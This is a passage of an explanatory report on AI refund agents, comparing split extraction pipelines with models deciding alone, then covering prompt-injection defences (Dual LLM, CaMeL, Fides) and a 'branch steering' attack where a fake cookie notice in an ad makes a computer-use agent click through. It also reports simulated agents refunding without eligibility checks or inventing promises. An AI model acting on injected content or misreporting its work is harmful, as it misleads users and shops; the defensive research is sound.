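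The legal scholars Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman wanted to know who would agree with the majority, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe*. They showed about 1,350 American adults a six-minute version of the chase and asked them to respond as jurors. The viewers first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, and afterwards answered questions about how dangerous Harris's driving was to the public and the police, whether the chase was worth the risk, who was more at fault, and whether the danger justified what Scott did.

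About three quarters agreed that it did. The average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), differed between groups:

| Group | Harris put the public at great risk of death | Ramming the car was justified |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Black | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More hierarchical values | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| More egalitarian values | 4.9 | 4.1 |

According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the conclusion was that Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, had privileged a conservative white male view. That overstates the data, because every group the researchers compared gave an average rating at or above the middle of the scale on whether the ramming was justified.

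People disagreed less about the danger to the public than about whether the ramming was justified. The disagreement test for evaluative fields would predict this, because two people who agree about how Harris drove may still disagree about what the police should have done. The study included no questions as basic as how many red lights he ran, so it can't show how much people differed in what they literally saw.

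The researchers attribute these differences to *cultural cognition*, the idea that people unconsciously form beliefs about facts that suit their group's values. This explanation calls for caution because nobody can randomly assign people a race or a set of values, so the differences could have other causes. Being Black was the strongest predictor in the statistical model, and Black viewers may have known more about how police chases begin. The measured traits together explained only 4–14% of the variation in answers.

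The largest contrasts come from simulated jurors. The model predicts that 87% of people like "Ron", a rich, very conservative white man from Arizona, would call the ramming justified. It predicts 36% for people like "Linda", a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest income. Few real jurors combine several such fairly extreme traits. The viewers also gave their first impressions, without the other evidence and discussion that a real jury would have had.

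### One protest with two causes

A later experiment avoided the problem of assigning traits by changing what viewers believed they were watching. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed all the viewers the same film of a demonstration. They led half to believe it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half to believe it was a protest outside a campus recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US military.

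The viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit by the protesters against the police, who had broken up the demonstration. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building.

According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the results, viewers with opposing values who were told the protest was for the same cause disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Viewers with similar values also gave different answers depending on which cause they were told. Both halves watched the same film, so the supposed cause is the natural explanation for this difference. Whether somebody blocked a door is much closer to a basic fact than whether a chase was worth the risk.

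This still doesn't prove that the viewers bent the facts to suit their side. Somebody who believes that anti-abortion protesters often block clinic doors might use that belief to interpret an ambiguous scene, as people often do with background knowledge. But the finding would then partly reflect a belief about such protesters in general, and a court or a shop usually wants a finding only about the particular people involved.

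The experiment varied the cause of the protest, which viewers weren't asked about, and kept the legal rule the same. For a refund agent, the closest parallel is a photograph that arrives with a message about a sick grandmother. The message is irrelevant to whether the lid is cracked, but an extractor that reads both together might be more likely to report a crack.

### Whether models do the same

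There is much less evidence about language models. The obvious experiment is to give a model the same photographs with and without the refund rule and count how many findings change, but published results of this kind seem to be scarce. The nearest evidence is the earlier finding that a famous backer's name shifted language models' ratings of a business model. This shows that a model's answer can depend on something outside the question, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is told what its answer will trigger.

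It isn't clear which way knowing the rule would move a model's findings. In the sentencing data, prosecutors consistently adjusted facts to suit outcomes and judges did not, and an extractor has no conviction rate to protect. But models are trained on text by people who do adjust facts this way, and developers train them to be helpful to whoever is asking. If a model is told that "true" means a refund, it might favor the customer, or it might require clearer evidence because money is at stake. Requiring clearer evidence is reasonable, but the developer should set that requirement in the acceptance check, where everyone can see it.

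A shop can run the test in an afternoon with a few hundred photographs and two versions of the damage question. One version says that damaged items get a refund, and the other says that the shop refuses returns of damaged items. Both should mention money and be about the same length, so that they differ mainly in what follows from answering "true".

Suppose that 100 of 500 findings differ between the versions, with 60 "true" only in the refund version and 40 "true" only in the refusal version. The rate of "true" is then 4 percentage points higher in the refund version (20 in 500). If the wording made no difference, the 100 changes would split about evenly, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10. A gap of 20 is two standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The shop should also ask the identical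 question twice, because models sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same.

For measured fields, a shop could borrow Tuttle's method by raising the scratch limit, say from 3 centimetres to 3.7, and checking whether measurements just above 3.7 become more common. A limit of 3.7 works better than 4 because people, and probably models, round to whole centimetres anyway. Tuttle concentrated on crack cocaine for a similar reason, since most other drug thresholds are round numbers such as 50 or 100 grams, where weights would cluster under any law.

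### Hiding the rule from the extractor

The simplest remedy is not to tell the extractor the rule. This is easy in a split pipeline because the model needs only the questions, whereas courts can't keep sentencing law from prosecutors, who know it as part of their job. A developer who pastes the entire refund policy into the extractor's prompt "for context" loses this advantage and gains very little.

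A model that isn't shown the rule may still be able to tell which findings would favour a refund. A form that asks for a delivery date, a price and whether the item arrived damaged is fairly obviously about refunds, and the customer probably asks for one in the first line of the message. The shop can do better by splitting the work into separate calls to the model, none of which needs to include the three-centimetre limit. In one call, the model gets only the photograph and reports the length of any scratch. In another, it reads the message and reports when the customer says the damage happened.

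An extractor that isn't given the customer's message will misread some photographs that the message would have helped it read correctly. For example, the customer may write that the dark line on the lid is a crack and not a reflection, or that the second picture shows the inside of the spout. The shop could pass on only the part of the message that identifies what is in each picture, but something has to select that part, probably another model that has read the story about the grandmother.

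The larger problem is that some fields make little sense unless their purpose is known. A scratch on the underside of a kettle doesn't matter to someone who wants to boil water, but it does to a shop that plans to resell the kettle as new. "Damaged" could reasonably be false for the first purpose and true for the second. If the extractor isn't given the purpose, its answer will depend on an assumed one, and nobody will know which. Hart's rule about vehicles in a park has the same problem.

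A developer can often give the finder a definition instead of the purpose. "Report any mark that would still be visible after washing" doesn't mention refunds and is less ambiguous than "damaged". The person who writes the definition knows the rule and may word the question with a result in mind, but they choose the wording once, before seeing any particular customer, and others can read it. A prosecutor, by contrast, decides how many grams to attribute to a defendant knowing who will serve the extra time.

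When no definition is adequate, the developer can explain what the field is for without saying what each answer leads to. "We want to know whether a buyer could use this kettle normally" gives the model a standard to apply. It also reveals roughly what the shop will do with the answer, so these are the fields to test with two versions of the question. If the findings differ between versions, asking for firmer evidence may help more than hiding the rule, as the stricter standard of proof in *Alleyne* appears to have done. The shop could require a second photograph before it accepts "true" in such a field, so that one borderline picture isn't enough.

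## Controlled comparisons of split pipelines with models that decide alone

Hiding the refund policy from the extractor only makes sense if the shop has split the work. The simpler design is to give one model the policy, the message and the photograph and ask it whether to pay. Several research teams have run both designs on the same cases, though the cases involved contracts, patient records and databases rather than refunds.

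The accuracy gain from splitting is b − c, where b is the share of cases that only the split pipeline gets right and c is the share that only the model deciding alone gets right. Splitting typically gains a case when the model alone reads the evidence correctly but misapplies the rule. It typically loses one when the form or the acceptance check discards something the model needed to decide correctly. Splitting should therefore help most when the rule is hard to apply and the fields are easy to fill in. The published comparisons mostly fit this, although few are as clear-cut as their headline numbers make them look.

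### Long lists and long questionnaires

Handschuh and colleagues gave a model a portfolio of 100 agreements, spread over 376 documents. On its own, the model correctly answered questions about a single decision and questions that took four steps of reasoning. But on six questions that asked for a complete list, it never produced an exact one. When the model only read the documents, while rules compiled the lists, the system got all ten questions right. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model working alone used a low reasoning setting and the two counts cover different numbers of questions.

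Code reliably keeps track of all 100 agreements, but that probably explains only part of the result. If the extractor had an independent 2% chance of misreading each agreement, a list that depended on all 100 would be exactly right only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), even with perfect rules. So the extractor must also have read the agreements very accurately, perhaps because it processed them one at a time. A developer could process them that way without a decision rule, by asking a model to decide about each agreement separately and using code to collect the answers.

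Reading the whole portfolio was also expensive, at 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. Ignoring the cost of running the rules, the split system becomes cheaper after about 36 questions on the same documents. A legal department with a fixed set of contracts could realistically ask that many. A shop usually reads each photograph for a single decision, so it can't spread the cost over several questions.

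Handschuh and colleagues also varied the length of the rule. Using invented intake questionnaires with 4 to 96 questions, they compared a reasoning model that had the rules in its prompt with a split system in which rules made the decisions. Up to 48 questions, the model got at least 58 of 60 cases right and the split system got all 60. The model got only 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 at 96. The researchers class 45 of its 50 errors at those two lengths as unsafe. The split system made no errors in 770 runs.

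The refund rule has four conditions, so a good model could probably apply it without help. On a simple review of five documents, a model deciding alone got all 12 runs right. It took a third as long as the split pipeline and cost 0.28 cents instead of 0.72.

Splitting the pipeline helped weak models much more than strong ones. A model with its reasoning switched off got 10 of 30 conversations right when it decided alone and all 30 when rules made the decisions. Of six models small enough to run locally, the largest with 70 billion parameters, one with 9 billion was good enough for the split system, but none was good enough to decide alone.

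Handschuh and colleagues tested a rule engine they had built themselves, and most of their cases are synthetic and use one family of models. But they fixed the designs and criteria before the runs.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Even a short rule can be hard to apply when its exceptions have exceptions. A shop might refuse to refund damaged goods if the customer caused the damage, but still refund them if the packaging made that damage likely. *Confidently Wrong* tested models on such rules in 225 scenarios about British citizenship, construction insurance and an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The models received the facts in ready-made fields, so they only had to apply the rules.

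In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In each of the other seven, it wrongly rejected someone who qualified through an exception. It failed all ten further attempts at each of these seven, so the errors weren't random. A new prompt that told the model to check every exception separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four, but also produced 20 wrongful approvals.

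By April most of these failures had disappeared. The model had the same name and its maker had announced no change, but it now got only about 1.5% of the spacecraft scenarios wrong. This weakens the case that models can't handle nested exceptions. It supports a different reason to put a shop's policy in code, which is that the policy shouldn't change overnight because a supplier has updated a model. But code protects only the judgment half of a split pipeline, because an update can just as easily change how the extractor reads photographs.

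The rule engine in *Confidently Wrong* matched the expected answers in all 225 scenarios. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the expected answers largely came from the same formalised rules.

Klein and Hoffart (2026), of the software company SAP, report a much worse failure in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*. They built small synthetic sales databases, half of them legal and half with one rule broken. For example, every order's total had to match its items, discounts and tax, and an order's status could change only in permitted ways, such as from pending to shipped. They gave GPT-5.5 the data, along with the code and tables that define the rules, and asked whether each database was legal. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 50 legal databases, and neither a higher reasoning setting nor a tool for running database queries changed that. Kimi-K2.6 accepted two.

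The researchers derived seven fixed queries from the same rules, and these queries separated legal from illegal databases perfectly. The queries were bound to do well because the rules also defined the right answers.

A single misunderstanding may account for most of GPT-5.5's score of zero out of 50. At the higher reasoning setting, it reported the same violation, a forbidden change of status, in every legal database. When it wrote its own queries, it misread the convention for recording an order's initial status. Misreading one rule is enough to make a model reject every database, just as misreading "Preventive" removed a whole class of failures in the maintenance study.

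A programmer could make this mistake too, but would find it the first time the code rejected a database known to be legal, and could then fix it for every database. Correcting one misreading by a model gives no assurance that it will get the next case right. This seems to be the main advantage of the fixed queries. Klein and Hoffart tested only two models at one point in time. Their experiment also didn't require extracting anything from a letter or a photograph, so it tests applying rules and has little bearing on reading.

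### One condition or several

*Confidently Wrong* also has the best test of both steps together, using nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions for language models. In the split pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in typed fields, and the engine applied a rule to them. Three models also answered the same questions alone. The pipeline got 900 of 949 cases right, compared with 871 for Sonnet alone and 879 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone.

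The average combines two groups of tasks with very different results. Three tasks involve rules with several parts. For instance, evidence is hearsay only if it is a statement, made out of court, and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The other six mostly involve a single question, such as whether a contract clause stops one party from suing.

| | Three multi-part tasks (99 cases) | Six other tasks (850 cases) |
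|---|---|---|
| Split pipeline | 96 (97%) | 804 (95%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 (76%) | 796 (94%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88 (89%) | 791 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 (90%) | 506 (60%) |

GPT-5.4's 60% mostly reflects a bad prompt. On one task, the model answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. Removing the worked examples from that prompt raised its score on the 154 held-out cases from 83 to 143, much closer to the pipeline's 150.

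The pipeline, which used Sonnet as its extractor, got 21 more cases right than Sonnet alone out of 99 on the multi-part tasks, and 8 more out of 850 on the others. The small gain on the others is expected, because when a rule has only one condition, the code just passes on what the extractor reports, and the pipeline is about as accurate as the extractor. For example, if "arrived damaged" were the only condition for a refund, the code would repeat the extractor's answer.

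The largest gains come from the three multi-part tasks, where the test is weakest. Everyone credited on the paper works for Aethis, which built and sells the engine. They chose these tasks because the tasks suited the engine, and they refined the pipeline's hints on the complete test set before setting half of it aside for the final score. The results on the six other tasks are more trustworthy, because the researchers drew those tasks at random, refined the hints on one half of the cases and ran the other half once. On those six, the pipeline's lead over Sonnet could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and its lead over Opus is borderline (p = 0.053). Even there, the pipeline benefited from refined hints, while the models alone got the benchmark's standard prompts.

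Swapping the extractor gives some idea of how much the results depend on which model reads the case. On all 94 hearsay cases, splitting raised Sonnet's accuracy from 77% to 90% but Opus's only from 83% to 86%. As in the experiments by Handschuh and colleagues, the better model had less to gain. Oddly, Opus did worse than Sonnet as the extractor, but only by four cases.

The paper also gives the counts behind b and c. Across all nine tasks, the pipeline was right and Sonnet alone was wrong in 44 cases, and the reverse was true in 15. The 15 losses therefore offset about a third of the gains. Most of the other studies report only totals, which don't show how many cases a pipeline got wrong that the model alone got right.

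### Scoring heart patients

Doctors have used fixed decision rules, called risk scores, for decades. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, for example, adds up points for age, diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The doctor fills in the items from the record and adds up the points, much as an extractor and a decision rule would.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 30 invented patient notes in Portuguese and English. Each model extracted the risk factors, estimated the patient's ten-year risk using a European score called SCORE2, and assigned a risk category. The researchers then ran each model's extracted values through the published formula in a spreadsheet, so that only the scoring changed.

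The score measures agreement with a panel of cardiologists, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 20 notes where it applied, the models' own categories scored between 0.15 and 0.61. When a spreadsheet formula did the last step, every model scored between 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-5 Nano, a cheap model that scored lowest on its own, improved from 0.15 to 0.87 with the formula, far above the best model's 0.61 without it.

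However, the prompt contained neither the formula nor the thresholds for the categories, so the models had to recall them from training, while the spreadsheet contained both. A shop that let a model decide on refunds would show it the refund policy. The recalculation also depended on the score being applicable, which some models judged badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly withheld the score for 55% of the patients who qualified for it, and correct arithmetic can't fix that error.

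*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the records of 255 heart patients in Berlin. It compared their results on three risk scores with those of expert cardiologists. Models deciding alone had an average agreement of 0.32 with the cardiologists, about the same as the 0.31 for the scores the treating doctors had recorded. A split pipeline reached 0.78.

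A third design in the study used the same fixed formula but reached only 0.39, so the formula alone does not explain this result. The two designs differed in the guidance they gave the extractor for filling in each item. The third design supplied passages retrieved from the medical literature, while the successful pipeline supplied instructions written by experts.

A score for bleeding risk shows why the instructions mattered. It gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160, but models working alone often used the everyday meaning of the word and gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was under control. The experts' instructions contained the exact criteria, the same remedy as replacing "damaged" with the length of the longest crack. They also contained some practical knowledge, such as that a recent blood-sugar result can reveal diabetes when the doctor's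 letter doesn't mention it. No model deciding alone was given those instructions, so the study doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.32 to 0.78 required a split.

Roeschl and colleagues checked the arithmetic separately by recalculating each model's total from the items it had reported. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which only requires adding points, the totals matched more than 97% of the time for every model. EuroSCORE II, a score for heart surgery, puts a weighted sum through a logistic function, and for five of the six models the reported score matched the recalculated one in at most 16% of cases. Code is clearly worth having for a formula like that, but it adds almost nothing to a sum of a few points, and the refund rule doesn't require a sum.

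In both medical studies, the extractors were weakest on items that call for interpretation. Ferreira Santos and colleagues scored extraction on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented items. The models scored at least 0.97 on traditional risk factors, but only 0.45 on obesity and 0.32 on a family history of early heart disease. SCORE2 uses neither, which partly explains why the spreadsheet worked so well. In the Berlin study, one weak item was a grade for how much heart failure limits a patient's daily life. The cardiologists also disagreed with each other most on items like this, so some of the pipeline's apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

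### When the form or the reader makes things worse

Requiring a word-for-word quotation for every value can make a split system score lower than a model that decides alone. When Handschuh and colleagues used an open model with 8 billion parameters as the extractor, the split system scored 45% and the same model alone scored 60%. The model often found the right value but couldn't copy the supporting words exactly, so the acceptance rule rejected correct values.

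This is an example of c in practice. Loosening the check would recover those values but also let in more unsupported ones. The developer has to measure both effects with the extractor they plan to use, and again after switching to another.

The maintenance study *Plant Memory* bears on the separate question of whether a model should do the reading at all. In every version, code produced the diagnoses. Text-matching rules did most of the reading, and a model served as a second reader. When the model could overrule the rules, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.0%, but that is a difference of only two answers out of 28, which is weak evidence on its own.

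The field-by-field results are more convincing. The hand-written rules identified the type of failure correctly in 89% of work orders and the model in 55%, and the rules were also more accurate on the other fields. But the comparison is biased towards the rules, because the developer wrote their list of abbreviations and synonyms alongside the program that generated the test data. A real factory would have used words missing from that list. The model, gpt-oss-120b, also ran at a low reasoning setting.

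Letting the model fill in blanks without overruling anything worked best. This raised accuracy from 93% to 95% on the repair that technicians had carried out and left the diagnoses unchanged. When the model disagreed with the rules, the system kept the rules' value and moved it up the queue for a person to check.

### What fixed rules don't look for

A model deciding alone can notice something that nobody told it to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, provides a rare measurement of this, and does so with a simulated support desk that issues refunds. A script handled each customer correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of those runs. Eight fixed rules and a language model with 14 billion parameters each looked for faults in the complete record of every run:

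| Fault | Eight rules | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Stops before finishing | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

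Neither raised a false alarm on the 100 correct runs. The rules caught every fault of four types but missed all faults of two others, because no rule required the agent to read the policy or checked the text of the reply. Better rules can close some gaps like these. Mohammadi added a rule that required the steps in a set order, and it caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy.

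But the new rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real AI agent that the original eight rules had passed. The script always took the same six steps, so a rule about their order never misfired on it. A real agent varies its steps, and a strict rule flags harmless variations along with mistakes. When the 14B model judged the same 47 runs, it flagged only four.

The model could not replace the rules either. It caught one invented promise, an apology with a voucher, every time, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. The rules and the 14B model together would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the 14B model alone. These models were small and the faults were artificial, and a stronger model might well catch more of the invented promises. The rules would still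 miss each invented promise until somebody wrote a rule for it.

Extractors also omit information, sometimes on purpose. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) tried to collect the facts of criminal cases from Slovak court judgments without the legal evaluation that follows them. They asked Gemini Flash 2.0 to copy out the passage describing what the offender did. In 91.75% of 400 judgments, its answer almost exactly matched the passage that law students had chosen. The match rate was 84% on 200 judgments picked for their difficulty.

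The judges had already done most of the work of separating fact from law. A Slovak verdict introduces the facts with a stock phrase such as "is found guilty that" and usually ends them with the word *teda*, meaning "thus". Text patterns without any model scored 89.5%. The result is good evidence that a model can find and copy a marked passage, but little evidence of whether it could separate fact from law on its own.

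The extracted passages also contain more than basic facts. The prompt defined a factual statement as including every legal element of the crime, such as intent or negligence. One of the prompt's examples concerns a mother whose two children missed 93 and 194 hours of school. Those hours are basic facts, but the passage also says she exposed the children "through negligence" to the danger of neglect by allowing them to lead an idle life. A pipeline that passed this on as a finding would give its decision rule the court's evaluation along with the school records.

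This is fine for researchers studying crime, since a court did find the mother negligent. It would be a problem for a shop whose extractor reads a courier's note that the customer "carelessly dropped the parcel". The extractor could quote the note exactly and still pass on the courier's opinion about who was to blame.

### Comparing the two designs on refund claims

On this evidence, splitting the four-line refund rule would probably not make the shop's decisions much more accurate. The rule is short and has no nested exceptions, and its only calculation is counting days. Most of the difficulty lies in judging the damage, and a model has to do that in either design. The answer could change if the shop sold thousands of products with different warranty terms, or had to find every order affected by a faulty batch. It would also change if the shop wanted to use a small, cheap model.

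The shop can find out by running both designs on a few hundred past claims that its staff have labelled. Both prompts should contain the same definitions, including any limit on crack length, a control the Berlin study lacked. The shop should then look only at the claims that exactly one design got right. If there are 20 of those and the pipeline got 15 right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the pipeline got 12 right, the shop has learned very little about accuracy and can choose on other grounds, such as cost or being able to trace a decision.

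Reading the five or eight claims that the pipeline spoiled may be more useful than knowing the total. They show whether the cause was a missing field, an overly strict acceptance check or a badly worded question, all of which the shop can fix.

Such a test would still be limited, like every comparison described here, by its benign inputs. The patient records were messy and some of the databases broke a rule, but nobody designed them to fool the model. Past refund claims would be only slightly more hostile, because the customers who sent them didn't yet know how the extractor worked.

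## Attacks on what an agent sees when its plan is fixed in advance

Security researchers test agents on hostile inputs, assuming that an attacker controls part of what an agent reads and knows roughly how the agent works. Most of the agents they study have broader jobs than handling refunds. A user might ask one to find a document and email it to a colleague, and no programmer can write a decision rule for every such request in advance. One defence is to have a model write the rule instead, as a plan, before any part of the system reads outside material that might contain a prompt injection.

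### Two models, one of them in quarantine

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`, and the quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. The privileged model sees the variable names but not their contents, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that could act on it.

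Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of them and pass it on. This keeps instructions out, but whoever wrote the text may still influence which category the model picks, as with "arrived damaged: true" on the refund form.

The harm from a wrong category depends on how the agent uses it. In a later variant that Willison describes, an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. Malicious text in a file could get that file sent to accounts, but it couldn't change the output for any other file.

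In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a more serious flaw, which Willison (2025) accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to read the address from them, and somebody who can edit the notes may get it to report a different one. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

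### Tracking where each value came from

DeepMind's answer was a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of which values came from which others. Willison gives an example along these lines:

```
email   = get last email
address = quarantined model: find Bob's address in email
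send reminder to address      (only if address is trusted)
```

The email comes from outside, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too, even if it is well formed. If the address matches a contact already trusted under the user's policy, the system sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

Willison likes that CaMeL doesn't rely on another model to spot attacks. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the 1% it misses. CaMeL's drawback, which the DeepMind researchers acknowledge, is that somebody has to write and maintain its policies. Users who see too many approval requests may also start approving all of them.

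*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a similar system built at Microsoft for agents that choose one step at a time. Each piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (public or secret). When the system combines two pieces, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted email is labeled untrusted. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

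The planner in Fides can store untrusted text in a variable without reading it, which keeps the planner's context trusted. If the planner needs information from the text, a quarantined model can return it in a fixed format. The answer's label also records the format, so a policy could accept a yes or no from a source whose free text it would reject.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking and chat tools while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Fides stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were removed, as they did against every other planner in the comparison. Much of the security therefore came from the checks on data, since separating the two models was not enough.

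The checks restricted Fides less than they restricted a basic planner, which could do very little under them because it puts everything it reads into its context. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% when the checks were off.

The same paper defines the tasks that a planner can complete without reading anything. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that correctly complete a task when the outside data is d. The task is *data-independent* if

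⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

which means that at least one sequence is right whatever the data turns out to be. "Forward my latest email to Anna" is data-independent. A refund claim is not, because paying is right for a cracked kettle and wrong for a sound one. Something that has read the customer's evidence has to influence what the agent does.

### Control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity

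Security researchers distinguish two guarantees an agent might offer. *Control-flow integrity* means that the agent takes only actions written into its approved plan. *Data-flow integrity* means that untrusted data cannot determine which of those actions the agent takes or set their critical values, such as the recipient of a payment.

| Design | What fixes the actions | What untrusted data can still do |
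|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | A model that sees only variable names | Set values, such as Bob's address |
| CaMeL without policies | A program written before anything reads the data | Set values and choose between the program's branches |
| CaMeL with policies | The same program | Whatever the policies allow |
| Fides with policies | A planner that chooses each step, with untrusted text hidden | Whatever the policies allow |

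A split pipeline for refunds has control-flow integrity almost automatically, since its code can only pay or not pay. But it can't have full data-flow integrity, because the customer's photograph is untrusted and is meant to help decide whether to pay. The shop can only limit which values the customer's material can affect.

### Planning for a screen that nobody has seen

Researchers first tested CaMeL and Fides with tools that have clear meanings, such as a function for sending email. A *computer-use agent* instead uses a screen, mouse and keyboard. It normally looks at the screen before every action, so text on any page can influence what it does next. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to computer-use agents. Their main version uses CaMeL, whose planner writes the entire program before the agent looks at the screen.

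The planner therefore has to guess what the screen will show. The browser might be closed, the page might open with a cookie notice, or the search box might be missing. This is Bohlen's problem of unforeseeable combinations again, and the researchers' solution was to write a great many branches. The program handles each step in three stages:

1. *Observe.* A quarantined vision model describes the screen, or code reads the text and buttons from the page.
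2. *Verify.* A quarantined language model compares this description with a statement the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and answers OK, fail or unknown.
3. *Act.* The program takes the branch for that answer and clicks or types. If it needs to click on something, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

The plans became much longer than those for typed tools:

| Average per plan | Typed tools (AgentDojo) | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, observe–verify–act |
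|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Around half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run on any given attempt, but the agent needs them. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the version with basic instructions solved 11 within three attempts, while the observe–verify–act version solved 35.

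Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The isolated version solved 62 of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while watching the screen. But it had five attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. On its first attempt it solved only 31, or 28%. That figure slightly understates its relative performance, because Claude would probably have failed some of the 109 tasks on a second run. Still, a user who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded should expect something closer to 28% than 57%.

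The Fides version did about as well within five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the CaMeL version. The researchers also had to relax Fides's rules, which normally hide the answers to all questions about the screen from the planner. The planner couldn't react to anything until they gave it access to the yes-or-no answers. Unlimited yes-or-no questions about a hidden text could eventually reveal all of it, so they allowed at most five uses of any one hidden value.

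### How a yes or no becomes a control signal

Nearly every plan for a web task contains a routine like this one:

```
if verify("a cookie notice is visible") is OK:
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
```

The program clicks if the answer to the first line is "OK" and otherwise moves on. Whoever controls what the vision model sees can therefore make the agent click, and may also control where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The attacker uses a false observation to send the program down a branch that the plan permits but the user did not intend for that situation.

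In one demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The vision model returned the notice's position, the program clicked on it, and the browser went to a site the attacker had chosen. The attack did not violate control-flow integrity, because the approved plan included clicking on a cookie notice.

An attacker cannot add actions to the plan, but can misdirect the ones it already contains. One false observation in a routine that almost every plan includes is enough to send the agent to the wrong site or waste its time. Moving money is much harder because the user must have asked for a payment, and the attacker must produce at least two false observations that fit together, such as the recipient field and the confirm button.

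By this reasoning, a refund agent is unusually vulnerable because its plan always ends in a possible payment, and one false finding can trigger that payment.

### Checking the observation

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of catching false observations. In the first, a separate model compares what the vision model reported with the page's underlying code. The second adds a model from another developer, which compares the report with the screenshot. They tried each check against a different form of the advertisement attack, and also on 17 harmless tasks:

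| Check | Attack | Attacks detected | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Advertisement made of a fixed image and a link | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure plus a second model | Advertisement with its own page code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely. With five detections in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Even 80% would be poor protection against an attacker who can try again. The two rows also don't show which check is better, since the checks faced different attacks.

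Each check also raised false alarms on three of the eight browser tasks, because it misclassified a genuine cookie notice as fake. The page-structure check also flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay.

The page-structure check has a more basic weakness. It relies on the page's code as independent evidence, but some advertising formats let the advertiser write part of that code. An attacker who places such an ad supplies both the picture and the code used to check it.

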